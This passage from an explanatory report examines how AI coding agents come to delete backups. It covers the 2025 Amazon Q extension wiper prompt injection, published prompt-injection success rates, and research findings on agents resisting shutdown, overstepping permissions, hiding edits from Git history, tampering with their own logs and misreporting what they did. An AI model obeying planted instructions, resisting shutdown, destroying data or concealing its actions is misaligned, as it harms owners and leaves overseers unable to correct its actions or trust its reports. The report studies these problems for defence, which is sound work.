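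The value of *q* is invented, and no benchmark measures it. The value of *p* is also uncertain, because it corresponds to only two violations in 75 runs, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.7% to 9%. It also assumes that the company's agents work without confirmation prompts and behave like the models in the benchmark. Independence is doubtful too, because agents given the same badly labelled storage may make the same mistake.

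To estimate how often the owner could not undo a deletion, the company would have to multiply its estimate of deletions by a fourth number, the share that also remove the recovery mechanism. OverEager-Gen, SNARE and OpenAI's published evaluations don't score that loss separately. SNARE's bait includes an old database backup, but the results don't show how often agents deleted it. The old settings file in OverEager-Gen is called a backup, but it is the only copy of the credentials, so deleting it is a loss of data, not of a recovery mechanism.

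A recovery test would need both an original and a working backup. After each run, the researchers would try to restore the original and record whether the agent had damaged the data, the backup, or the keys and accounts needed to use it. The existing tests would count both PocketOS and the children's education business as data loss, although only PocketOS lost its backups in the deletion itself.

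## Deletion ordered by an outsider: the Amazon Q extension

In the benchmarks, agents overstepped while trying to complete a harmless request. In July 2025 an outsider hid an order to delete users' data inside the Amazon Q Developer extension, a coding agent for the editor Visual Studio Code, and Amazon shipped the altered version to customers. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch. No one has shown that the order deleted anything.

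### From a repository token to a release

AWS develops the extension in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change through a pull request. AWS says it had given CodeBuild, its service for automatically compiling and testing code, a GitHub token with inappropriately broad permissions. According to a second AWS bulletin (2025), CodeBuild automatically ran code from pull requests, which let the intruder extract the token from the build system's memory. The token gave access to the extension's repository and that of a software kit for Microsoft's .NET platform.

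Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the next steps through GitHub's public records. On the evening of 13 July (UTC), an account called lkmanka58 put the deletion order into a file that another account had added that day, supposedly as a backup. Twenty minutes later, lkmanka58 changed the packaging script to fetch the file only when building a release, which kept the planted code out of tests. AWS released version 1.84.0, which contained the code, on 17 July.

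By then, outside researchers had reported a way to change the code without approval. AWS's security staff found the planted commit while investigating, according to an early version of the bulletin quoted in AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q*. AWS revoked the token, removed the code late on 18 July and released version 1.85.0 early the next morning. GitHub timestamps show that 1.84.0 was the newest version for just over 31 hours, although CyberInsider says it remained available for at least 48.

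The news site 404 Media broke the story on the morning of 23 July, and AWS published its bulletin that evening. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-8217 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and INCIBE lists its severity as medium. AWS told customers to stop using version 1.84.0 and any copies derived from it, because existing installations still contained the planted code.

### Why the order failed

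According to INCIBE, the code ran when a user opened the extension, but the syntax error that AWS found, a mistake in how the code was written, stopped it from calling the agent. *CodeBreach*, a later study by the security company Wiz of similar weaknesses at Amazon, also says that the code ran on users' machines and failed because of a typo. If so, no model received the order, and the case does not show whether Amazon Q would have obeyed it.

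The intruder gave a different explanation in messages to 404 Media, saying they had made the code defective on purpose, as a warning, to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security. The two accounts are compatible, because the intruder could have put the error there deliberately. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* calls the error "likely intentional". The intruder took care to hide the change, but both a real attacker and someone staging a warning would have done so to get past Amazon's review. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* judged the actual risk to be low, but reported the intruder's claim that they could have done much more damage with the same access. That claim is plausible whatever the motive, since the intruder could probably have shipped working code the same way.

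Amazon has confirmed that the token was stolen, the commit was planted and the code was distributed to customers, but it says no customer's resources were affected. The Stack reports that the cloud commentator Corey Quinn disputed that Amazon could know this. The intruder had told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's machine, where Amazon could not look. Quinn's objection is much weaker if the same syntax error stopped every copy of the code from reaching the agent. Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, reports that some users said the order had triggered on their systems without visible damage. They may have seen the planted code start and fail.

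Outsiders could read the planted commit but could not determine how the intruder got in. The intruder claimed to have received administrator credentials after a pull request in late June, but Zenity Labs found no trace of one in GitHub's records. The intruder's account and repositories had since disappeared from GitHub, according to mbgsec (2025), the blog where the Zenity timeline first appeared. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, asked AWS when the intruder obtained the token, what else it gave access to and which records AWS had asked GitHub to delete. The Stack listed these questions as unanswered.

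### An order that never mentioned backups

Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* prints the order. The intruder told the agent to return the computer to a nearly new condition, starting with the user's files. The agent was then to look for AWS credentials on the machine and use them to delete cloud resources, such as servers, the contents of storage buckets, and user accounts. The intruder did not mention backups or snapshots.

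The intruder's instructions were therefore hostile, but they threatened recovery only because they were broad. The intruder did not tell the agent to find the backups first or to check afterwards that none remained. Because the instructions listed cloud deletions only as examples, an agent might also have deleted snapshots, or it might have stopped after the kinds of resource named.

The agent could have locked a customer out of surviving backups by deleting the customer's user accounts. The AWS root login is separate from those accounts and would remain, but someone at the company would need its password and second factor to hand, and would then have to recreate the users and their permissions during the emergency. Meanwhile, any scheduled backup job that ran under a deleted user would have stopped.

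### What a customer would have had left

Suppose the planted code had worked and the agent had obeyed. A developer at a small company has version 1.84.0 of the extension on a laptop that also holds a project, its local Git history, and administrator credentials for the company's main AWS account. Each night the company saves a backup of its database to a bucket in that account. Each week it copies the latest backup to a second account, for which the laptop has no credentials.

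The local Git history might have survived, because the intruder told the agent to ignore hidden folders and Git keeps a project's history in one. But that hidden folder sits inside the project folder, so the agent would have deleted the history too if it had deleted the whole project folder instead of removing the visible files one by one. Either way, the developer would have lost any uncommitted work.

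The agent would probably have deleted the nightly backups. The developer's credentials allowed it to, and the order covered the contents of storage buckets, so the agent would not have needed to recognise the files as backups. If the company had set the bucket to keep earlier versions of deleted files, it might have recovered the backups. An agent with administrator rights could have deleted those versions too, although the order did not mention them.

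If the laptop had no way into the second account, the weekly copy there would have survived, and the company would have lost at most about a week of data. If the developer had ever saved a login for that account on the laptop, the order would have covered it too, because the agent was told to use any AWS credentials it found. Restoring the data could also have stalled if staff got into the second account through their user accounts in the first, because the agent would have deleted those.

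### Why the intruder needed no customer's password

The intruder stole a token that gave access to Amazon's code repositories but not to any customer's account. The agent already had access to the customers' systems. Norm Hardy described this kind of problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. In his example, a compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a system folder that also held the billing records. A user with no right to change those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it.

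The operating system had checked the compiler's permission, which was valid. But it had no information showing that the compiler held this permission for its own statistics and was now using it for a user who had no such right. The compiler was a deputy for two parties, and it used one party's authority to carry out the other's request.

An injected agent is in the same position, since it follows an outsider's instruction using the developer's permissions. Its requests come from the developer's usual machine with the usual credentials, so monitoring for stolen passwords or unfamiliar logins may not detect them.

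AWS fixed several other injection flaws in Amazon Q and its Kiro coding tool in 2025 by requiring a person to confirm the commands involved. This safeguard would not have been enough here, because the planted code was written to start the agent with its confirmations switched off, as Zenity Labs' reconstruction shows.

Hardy proposed that a request should carry the permission it relies on. The user in his example could then have directed the output only to files the user was allowed to change. This is harder to apply to a language model, which cannot reliably attach different permissions to its user's words and an outsider's. Withholding permission to delete backups still works, no matter who wrote the instruction.

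### How often agents obey planted text

Developers now publish the results of prompt-injection tests in the system cards that accompany their models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's July 2026 comparison on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The figures give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

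| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes the benchmark as general, so the rates are not specific to coding agents.

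Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's June system card, gives an attack success rate in coding of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacks adapted to the model's responses, with 200 attempts at each scenario. According to VentureBeat, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% by the 200th.

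OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack reaches the model. In an August update to the company's GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks that an automated attacker wrote into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher failure rates for attacks that came through tools or outside content, which is how a coding agent would usually encounter them.

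Researchers outside the laboratories have found far higher rates. Singh, Yang and Chen at Concordia University planted instructions in software bug reports, which developers often ask an agent to read and resolve. They produced 696 hostile variants of six reports for two real open-source projects. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, puts the success rate at 79%.

The security firm Forever tested a different route of attack, through the instruction file that a coding agent reads when it starts work in a folder. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), OpenAI's Codex ran the planted program in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code made a harmful change to its settings about half the time when it read a file that the researchers had written for it. Forever sells protection against such attacks, and its researchers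 were looking for a method that worked, so these are not rates for a typical attack.

Part of the gap probably comes from how much the agent is supposed to trust the text. A developer can train a model to ignore commands in a web page, but an agent is meant to follow its project's instruction file. The planted code in the Amazon extension was meant to pass its order to the agent as the opening request, which an agent is supposed to trust even more. A model that ignored every command in outside text could still have mistaken this one for its user's. Its only reason to refuse would have been how destructive the request was.

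Even at a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, an outsider whose planted text reached 10,000 agents could expect about 20 successes, if the text worked as well as those in the Gray Swan test. Discussing a test in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepted that training had made the attacks much harder, but still advised against any production system in which an injection "could cause irreversible damage".

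### Planted instructions since 2025

Attackers have continued to plant instructions for coding agents. Forever began its tests after finding a hostile instruction file, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines, on a customer's computer. The file was meant to make Codex install a malicious package, but Forever's software stopped the installation.

The OECD's *Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant Vulnerability Exposes Cloud Credentials* (2026) describes another serious flaw in Amazon Q. The assistant ran settings files included in a project without asking the user. An attacker could use such a file to run code and steal cloud credentials, then use those credentials to delete backups without using the agent.

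Neither report describes any loss of data or backups, and neither attack was aimed at deletion. That is weak evidence that no planted instruction has destroyed any, because companies do not always publish their losses and a successful injection could look like an accident. After either an injection or a mistake, the provider's log would show the agent deleting storage with its user's credentials, so the owner would have to find the planted text to know it was an attack.

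## Deletion by the model's own choice, and how to tell it from error

The planted code in the Amazon extension was meant to make an agent carry out an outsider's order. An agent could also delete backups for its own reasons, because restoring from them would undo something it was trying to achieve. Models have interfered with oversight in laboratory tests and, very rarely, have hidden their actions during real work. No one has publicly confirmed a case of a deployed agent destroying backups to prevent recovery.

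### Why an agent might want to prevent undo

Suppose a company tells an agent to move its billing to a new system and keep it there. The agent reads in the staff's messages that the finance team plans to restore the old system from last week's snapshot. Deleting the snapshot would make the move more likely to last. Pursuing a result that a restoration would cancel is enough to give the agent a reason to delete the snapshot, even if it doesn't resent its owner or fear being shut down.

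Deleting the backup serves such a goal only if

(*b* − *d*) × *V* > *c*,

where *V* is what the goal gains if the change lasts, *b* is the chance that people will reverse the change while the backup exists, *d* is the chance that they will reverse it without the backup, and *c* is what the deletion costs the goal. For most jobs the left side is close to zero, because nobody intends to bring back a repaired bug. Deletion can also backfire. If the missing snapshot leads the finance team to investigate and rebuild the old system by hand, *d* may be higher than *b*.

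The inequality shows only when an agent could have a motive. A model would also have to care what happens after its task ends, foresee the reversal, know where the backups are and act on all of this. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview describes a related, broader worry that a model might seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Anthropic looked for training tasks that rewarded goals reaching far beyond the task itself, or in which gaining influence would help a model do well. It found none that scored highly on these criteria, and it considers the risk relatively low for this model. But its general review of training tasks missed some problems.

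*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar distinction about evidence that models resist being shut down. Evidence that some current systems resist in some situations may not be enough to support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when the result would be catastrophic. Likewise, evidence that a model edits its own log in a test does not show that it would delete a company's snapshots.

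### What models do in tests

In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that some models disabled oversight when it conflicted with their goal. Apollo also found that these models denied doing so when confronted, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts.

Later experiments tested whether models let people stop them. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems to fetch one at a time. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. They concluded that resistance can arise in some leading systems and may be hard to remove. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues from the same data that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

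Shutdown tests usually begin when the order to stop arrives. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which can turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, covers seven models, three collections of software tasks and six kinds of interruption. It measures whether an agent complies with a request to stop, but not whether the agent would try to prevent anyone from sending one. Deleting a snapshot before anyone thinks of restoring it is preventive in the same way, so a model could obey every shutdown request and still be untested on the behaviour that matters for backups.

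Sabotage tests come somewhat closer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports work by outside testers, whom Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, identify as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had two unreleased versions of the model work as AI research agents. Left to start from scratch, the model never compromised the research. The testers then handed it work in which an agent had already begun to compromise the research in small ways, and recorded how often it carried on:

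| Model | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |

Agents can also alter the records of their own actions. These records are not backups, but people need them to find out what happened and when. In *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) tested ten pairings of model and agent software, and all ten altered such records at least once when an undisclosed scoring rule rewarded it.

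*Truthgate* (2026) reports the opposite result from a different set-up. The agents could edit the transcript of their own session, and for half of the tasks they were told in the instructions that a reviewer would read it. None of their commands touched the folder containing the transcript. They also made no false final claims in 40 cases, so they may have had nothing to hide. Both results would be consistent with agents tampering with records mainly when they benefit from it.

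A large incident in July 2026 supports that reading. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which some tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had found an illegitimate way to produce the answers and believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they worked extensively to alter or delete the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained falsified passages, all on a small scale.

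The agents wrongly believed that the grader made that check, but the belief still gave them a motive of the kind the inequality describes. They tried to get rid of a record to protect their test score from the grader, and the investigation does not describe any attempt to stop Hugging Face from restoring its systems.

Agents evade monitoring in real use as well as in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions studied by Transluce, a research organisation. In one example, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Severe evasion covers much more than hiding evidence or destroying a recovery mechanism, so the 2% figure is a poor guide to how often agents would do either.

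### Changes kept out of the version history

The best-documented case involving a recovery mechanism occurred when Anthropic staff used early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, before its limited release in April 2026. According to Anthropic, the model found a way to edit files it lacked permission to change, then took further steps to keep those edits out of the Git change history. Anthropic reports that early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed, and then tried to conceal them, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions.

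As the card describes it, the model did not delete any earlier version of the files, so someone who noticed the edits could presumably have restored the last recorded version. But people can use a version history to undo only the changes they find, and this history would have given them no reason to look for any.

A later part of the card analyses what appears to be the same episode. The model called its approach "sneaky" and arranged for the workaround to remove itself after running. In a code comment, it said this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic considers this explanation technically plausible, since programmers dislike clutter in such comparisons. It also found patterns in the model's internal activity associated with strategic manipulation and concealment while the model was writing and running the cleanup.

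Anthropic detected clear cover-ups only in earlier versions of the model, not in the final one. It found them in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, but warns that the rate could be higher where the opportunity to cover something up is more obvious. These findings exclude any cover-ups it failed to detect. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. It says such tendencies "do not appear to be completely absent" from the final version.

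Later assessments have moved in both directions. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of the next model, Claude Mythos 5, as very low. By September, in the Mythos 5.1 card, it reported more uncertainty because of recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests.

### Whether the tests are contrived

Critics of this research argue that evaluators set up situations in which bad behaviour is the obvious next step, then report that the model behaved badly. The sabotage test is open to this criticism because the testers wrote the first steps of the sabotage. Anthropic agrees that the result is not a direct proxy for behaviour in deployment, where a model would have to start the sabotage itself. It argues that the test is still useful because it measures whether a model that finds sabotage in its own earlier work will report it or continue.

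Another version of the objection is that the models misunderstood. A model told to solve every problem may reasonably treat a shutdown as an obstacle unless it is told that stopping is acceptable. Schlatter and colleagues checked this by moving the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Models usually give the system prompt more weight, so resistance should have fallen, but *The Law of Stop* reports that it rose. That counts against simple confusion over whose instruction took priority, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* still questions whether the findings are strong evidence about situations where both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

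Some staged scenarios also give the model a motive. Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models in a scenario where suppressing evidence would protect a company's profits. Most suppressed it, while some resisted. Because the aim belongs to the fictional employer, the result is evidence about whether a model would obey an owner who wants records destroyed, but much weaker evidence about whether it would destroy them for its own purposes.

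Artificial tests can also make a model look better than it is. Anthropic's internal analysis indicated that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. In one experiment, the model correctly distinguished real work from imitations 78% of the time. The outside testers found no unprompted sabotage, but they therefore advised caution about that result. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that test results alone are a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume.

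The evaluators' best reply is that nobody designed the Git case as a test. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early version for misalignment. It found no coherent hostile goals and approved the model for internal use. The tests missed the most worrying behaviour, including the cover-ups, which came to light only later, while staff were using the model for ordinary work.

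### No confirmed case, and what that is worth

The closest cases to deliberate destruction of backups all involve records of agents' activity. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to erase or modify their own activity logs during internal tests, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. The article also covers an investigation by the forensics firm Asymmetric Security into OpenAI agents that had gained unauthorised access to government websites and used private accounts and temporary mailboxes that made their activity hard to trace.

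According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, Asymmetric could not tell whether the agents were hiding deliberately or whether the apparent concealment was a side effect of restrictions imposed during a test. An agent barred from ordinary data-collection tools might use a private account simply because it works, and the records of its actions would look much the same as if it were trying to hide.

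The absence of a confirmed case should reassure owners only to the extent that people would detect one. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that current models still seem relatively bad at concealment, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. This is reassuring, but it is based on incidents that people discovered, which would not include a successful cover-up.

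*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gives less reason for confidence. People examined records of AI research projects, some of which had been deliberately sabotaged. The records included file changes and commands but not the full private reasoning. Over 104 audits, the chance that a human auditor would rate a randomly chosen sabotaged project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one was 0.588, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, the auditors identified 25.2% of the main mechanisms of sabotage. Missing backups are easier to notice than a subtle flaw in an experiment, but working out why they are missing is a similar problem.

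### How to infer intent

An investigator cannot observe an agent's aim directly, so must look for behavior that is more likely if the agent wanted to prevent recovery than if it made a mistake.

An agent cannot intend to destroy a backup it doesn't know about, so the investigator should first look for moments when the agent listed the backups, read documentation about them or mentioned them in its reasoning. Having the information available doesn't prove that the agent understood the danger, because it may read a warning and not take it into account. Even an agent that knows it is deleting a backup may believe that a newer one exists.

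The order of deletions can also help distinguish a deliberate choice from an error. An agent trying to make data unrecoverable has reason to delete the backups first, while the original is intact and nobody has a reason to make a new copy. In an accident, the backups usually disappear at the same time as the original or in no meaningful order. But a cleanup script that starts with the oldest files may also reach the backups first, and an agent short of disk space may delete old snapshots to make room for its work.

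Concealment suggests that the agent recognised the act as forbidden, but people can hide an honest mistake, and models seem able to do the same. In another Mythos Preview episode, staff had told the model not to read certain records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model then submitted that answer and widened the margin of error around it to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic found no worrying internal activity when the model wrote the search, but did find patterns associated with cheating once the answer appeared, and concluded that the search was a genuine accident. An investigator who finds that an agent hid a deletion therefore still has to establish whether the deletion was deliberate.

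None of these signs is decisive alone, because deliberate erasure is presumably so rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a lost backup was deleted deliberately. The investigator then learns that the backups were deleted first, and estimates that this order is 20 times as common in deliberate cases as in accidents. The odds rise to 20 to 1,000, or a probability of about 2%. If the agent also tried to hide the deletion, and that is another 20 times as common in deliberate cases, the odds rise to 400 to 1,000, or about 29%. Multiplying in this way assumes that the two signs are independent, which they may not be. An agent that wrongly believes it is clearing out a disposable test system might delete the backups first and the logs afterwards, so one mistake could produce both signs.

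Reruns can test the agent's motive. The investigator recreates the situation just before the deletion in an isolated copy and lets the agent continue from there many times. In half of the reruns, restoring the backup would undo what the agent achieved, while in the other half it would not, for example because the agent's result is stored elsewhere. If the agent deletes the backup in 30 of 100 runs under the first condition and 28 of 100 under the second, it is probably not acting mainly to protect its result, and a habit or a misreading is more likely. A drop from 30 to 2 would be strong evidence that the agent deleted the backup to prevent recovery.

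Anthropic has used part of this method. It collected internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each record off just before the destructive action and had both models choose what to do next. Even then, the models chose a destructive action less than half the time, so a single deletion is weak evidence of a stable tendency. Anthropic did not vary whether undoing changes would threaten the model's goal, so its comparison measures recklessness rather than deletion to protect a goal.

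Reruns have two practical limits. If the agent deletes the backup in one run out of 1,000 on average, an investigator who does 1,000 reruns has a 37% chance of never seeing the deletion. And a model that can often tell tests from real work may behave differently in a rerun.

### Stated reasoning, internal activity and confessions

What a model writes before it acts is usually the most useful evidence of its aim, because the model wrote it at the time of the decision and not in answer to an accusation. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning about the grader in the Hugging Face case, so they could explain why the agents wanted evidence gone. By contrast, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* relied on about 18,000 public posts by another group of agents, without access to their private reasoning, which it expects would reveal much more about their motives.

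Written reasoning can still mislead. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in the sabotage test, its output didn't match its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. The sabotage was visible in the reasoning but not in the output. But in one training episode, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was working out how to hide certain actions from a grader, and none of this appeared in its written reasoning. Anthropic still finds the model's reasoning generally readable and predictive of what it does. Rein recommends treating an agent's reasoning and transcripts as untrusted when the agent may be the adversary.

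Researchers can look inside a model for evidence that does not depend on what it chooses to write. One technique identifies features, which are patterns of activity that tend to appear with a particular concept, such as secrecy or breaking a rule. Another, an activation verbalizer, turns the model's internal state into a description in words. In one Mythos Preview session, a safety filter blocked a command and the model planned a way round it. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the active features as a sign that the model was getting round a check, not as evidence that it thought doing so was wrong.

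Anthropic's experiments also suggest that these features are not a reliable measure of what the model wants. In a session where the model was hunting for credentials, researchers strengthened a feature associated with unsafe code. The model became less likely to continue, and often stopped and called the task unsafe. Such a feature can therefore be active during either a dangerous act or a refusal. Most owners also can't get this evidence, because it requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give.

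Explanations written afterwards are the weakest of the three. When an owner asks an agent why it deleted something, the model bases its answer on the session record and the wording of the question. It can correctly identify the command it ran from the record, but it has no dependable memory of what caused the choice, and an angry question encourages an apology whether or not the apology is accurate. A hostile agent would also have good reason to call the deletion an accident, so it could give the same explanation as an agent that made a mistake.

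An early version of Mythos Preview, whose instructions allowed it only to read information, tried to post a comment on GitHub. It used a command labelled as a dry run, but the command would actually have posted the comment. When the software blocked the command, the model falsely claimed that the attempt was an accident. Anthropic found clearly dishonest behaviour of this sort in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses, and no clear instance in the final version.

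Agents also misreport without any sign of a motive. In a study of six agents, a researcher insisted that one of them, Ash, delete a confidential email. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes how Ash, which lacked the right tool, reset its own mail program and reported the problem solved. Ash had only cut off its own access, and the email was still in the online mailbox. In several other cases, the researchers also found that what agents reported didn't match the actual state of the system.

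A report that the agent volunteers is better evidence than one it gives under questioning, especially if the owner can check it. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in his lecture notes. When he returned from lunch, he found a message saying that the agent had accidentally deleted his syllabus and a set of notes and had not restored them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent asked whether he could recover the files from Dropbox, and that they were later recovered from there. An agent trying to prevent recovery would be unlikely to point its user to the surviving copy. When Baude objected, the agent apologized, saying that he was right to be angry and that it had been careless, but it added nothing that would help establish what had happened.

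### Applying the tests

PocketOS and the hidden Git changes come out very differently:

| Test | PocketOS | Hidden Git changes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent know what it was affecting? | It later said it had guessed that only staging was affected | Probably, judging by its words and internal activity |
| Did the backups go before the data? | One request removed both | It deleted no backups |
| Did it conceal the act? | No sign of this | Yes, though it gave a harmless reason |
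| Would it do the same if undo posed no threat? | No known reruns | No known reruns |

On the present evidence, the PocketOS deletion was an accident caused by a bad decision, and this conclusion does not depend on the agent's confession. The agent was trying to get past a credential mismatch and did not single out the backups, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that it tried to hide what it had done. There is also no sign that it expected anyone to restore storage it had treated as disposable, although it could have had a motive to prevent this, since restoring the volume might have brought the mismatch back. A rerun with the backups in a separate account would help to settle the matter. If the agent again deleted the volume but ignored the backups, that would indicate that preventing recovery was not part of its plan.

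The Git case is harder. The model knew that it lacked permission, and its internal activity supports the view that it was hiding its edits. The comment about clean comparisons was made at the time, so it is better evidence than a later excuse, but someone hiding an edit would also want a respectable reason on record. Rerunning the task with permission to edit the files could help distinguish tidiness from concealment. Tidiness would look more likely if the model still kept the changes out of the history, and concealment would look more likely if it recorded them normally.

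Proof that the model meant to conceal what it did would not show why. It may have been trying to stop people from reversing the edits, or only to avoid blame for how it had made them. Anthropic's conclusion that it was trying to finish its user's task fits both. Hiding the evidence could be enough to avoid blame, but a model trying to prevent reversal would still have a reason to delete the remaining copies.

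## Why more copies stop accidents but not an adversary

The usual protection against losing a backup is to keep several. This works well against accidents, but the risk of losing every copy can't fall below the risk that a single event destroys them all. When an agent is trying to prevent recovery, the number of copies matters far less than whether at least one is out of its reach.

### The arithmetic of accidents

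Suppose a company keeps *n* copies of its data, and each copy has a probability *p* of disappearing before anyone notices and replaces it. If the losses are independent, meaning that one loss makes another no more likely, the probability that all the copies disappear is

*p*ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01 and three copies, that is one in a million.

Real copies rarely fail so independently. Engineers call an event that disables several components at once a common cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can defeat the purpose of having spares. One way to allow for them, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes, is to attribute a fixed share of each component's failures to a shared cause. If a share *b* of losses hits every copy at once, the probability of losing everything is about

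*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ.

The term *bp* is the chance of the shared event, and the other term is the chance that all the copies fail separately. With *p* = 0.01, *n* = 3 and *b* = 0.1, the two terms are 0.001 and 0.0000007. The company should expect to lose every copy about one time in a thousand, compared with one in a million if the copies failed independently.

Adding copies barely reduces this risk, because *bp* does not depend on *n*. With ten copies, the risk would still be about one in a thousand. With three copies, reducing *b* to 0.01 would cut it to about one in 10,000. A company therefore gains more by moving one copy somewhere separate than by adding seven in the same place.

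Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the failure of one copy makes the next failure come sooner. For their example disk, their formula implies that each extra copy multiplies the expected time to total loss by about 4 million if failures are independent, but by only 10 under the strongest correlation they consider.

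Baker and colleagues' examples show how easily copies come to share a weakness. In a six-month log of faults in a 368-disk system at Berkeley, a single power failure accounted for 22% of all machine restarts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a data centre in New York switched over correctly to a second site across the river, but chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it, and eventually the site could not keep running without them. A shared encryption key is another such weakness. Baker and colleagues also point out that when one administration controls every copy, a single human error can damage all of them. An agent working under an administrator's account can make the same error.

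The value of *p* depends on how soon people notice that a copy is gone. In one of Baker and colleagues' calculations, a pair of disks that nobody checks for hidden damage has a 79% chance of losing data within 50 years. Checking three times a year cuts that to 0.8%, or to 7.8% if failures are moderately correlated.

Nobody has measured *b* for deletions by agents, but its value is clear in some cases. If an agent deletes a volume that holds every copy, *b* is 1 and the formula reduces to *p*, however many copies there are. An agent that misinterpreted its task as permanent erasure would also push *b* towards 1.

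### When someone chooses what to delete

These formulas assume that chance decides which copies disappear. An adversary decides instead, and keeps going after a failure.

Suppose that a hijacked agent knows about every copy and can reach them all, and that each attempt to delete one succeeds 99% of the time. The agent destroys all of three copies with probability 97%, and all of ten with probability 90%. If it retries each failed deletion once, with the same chance of success, the probability of destroying all ten rises to 99.9%, so the seven extra copies add almost no protection. But if the agent cannot reach one of the copies, deleting all the others does not prevent recovery.

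Extra copies within an agent's reach give limited protection against deliberate deletion. Deleting them takes time, so somebody may notice, and the agent may overlook one. But software deletes quickly, as in the case of the script that emptied a Windows developer's project, and an overlooked copy protects the owner only until the agent reads the backup schedule or lists the account's storage. Extra copies can also give an agent more access, because a backup of a server contains any passwords stored on that server.

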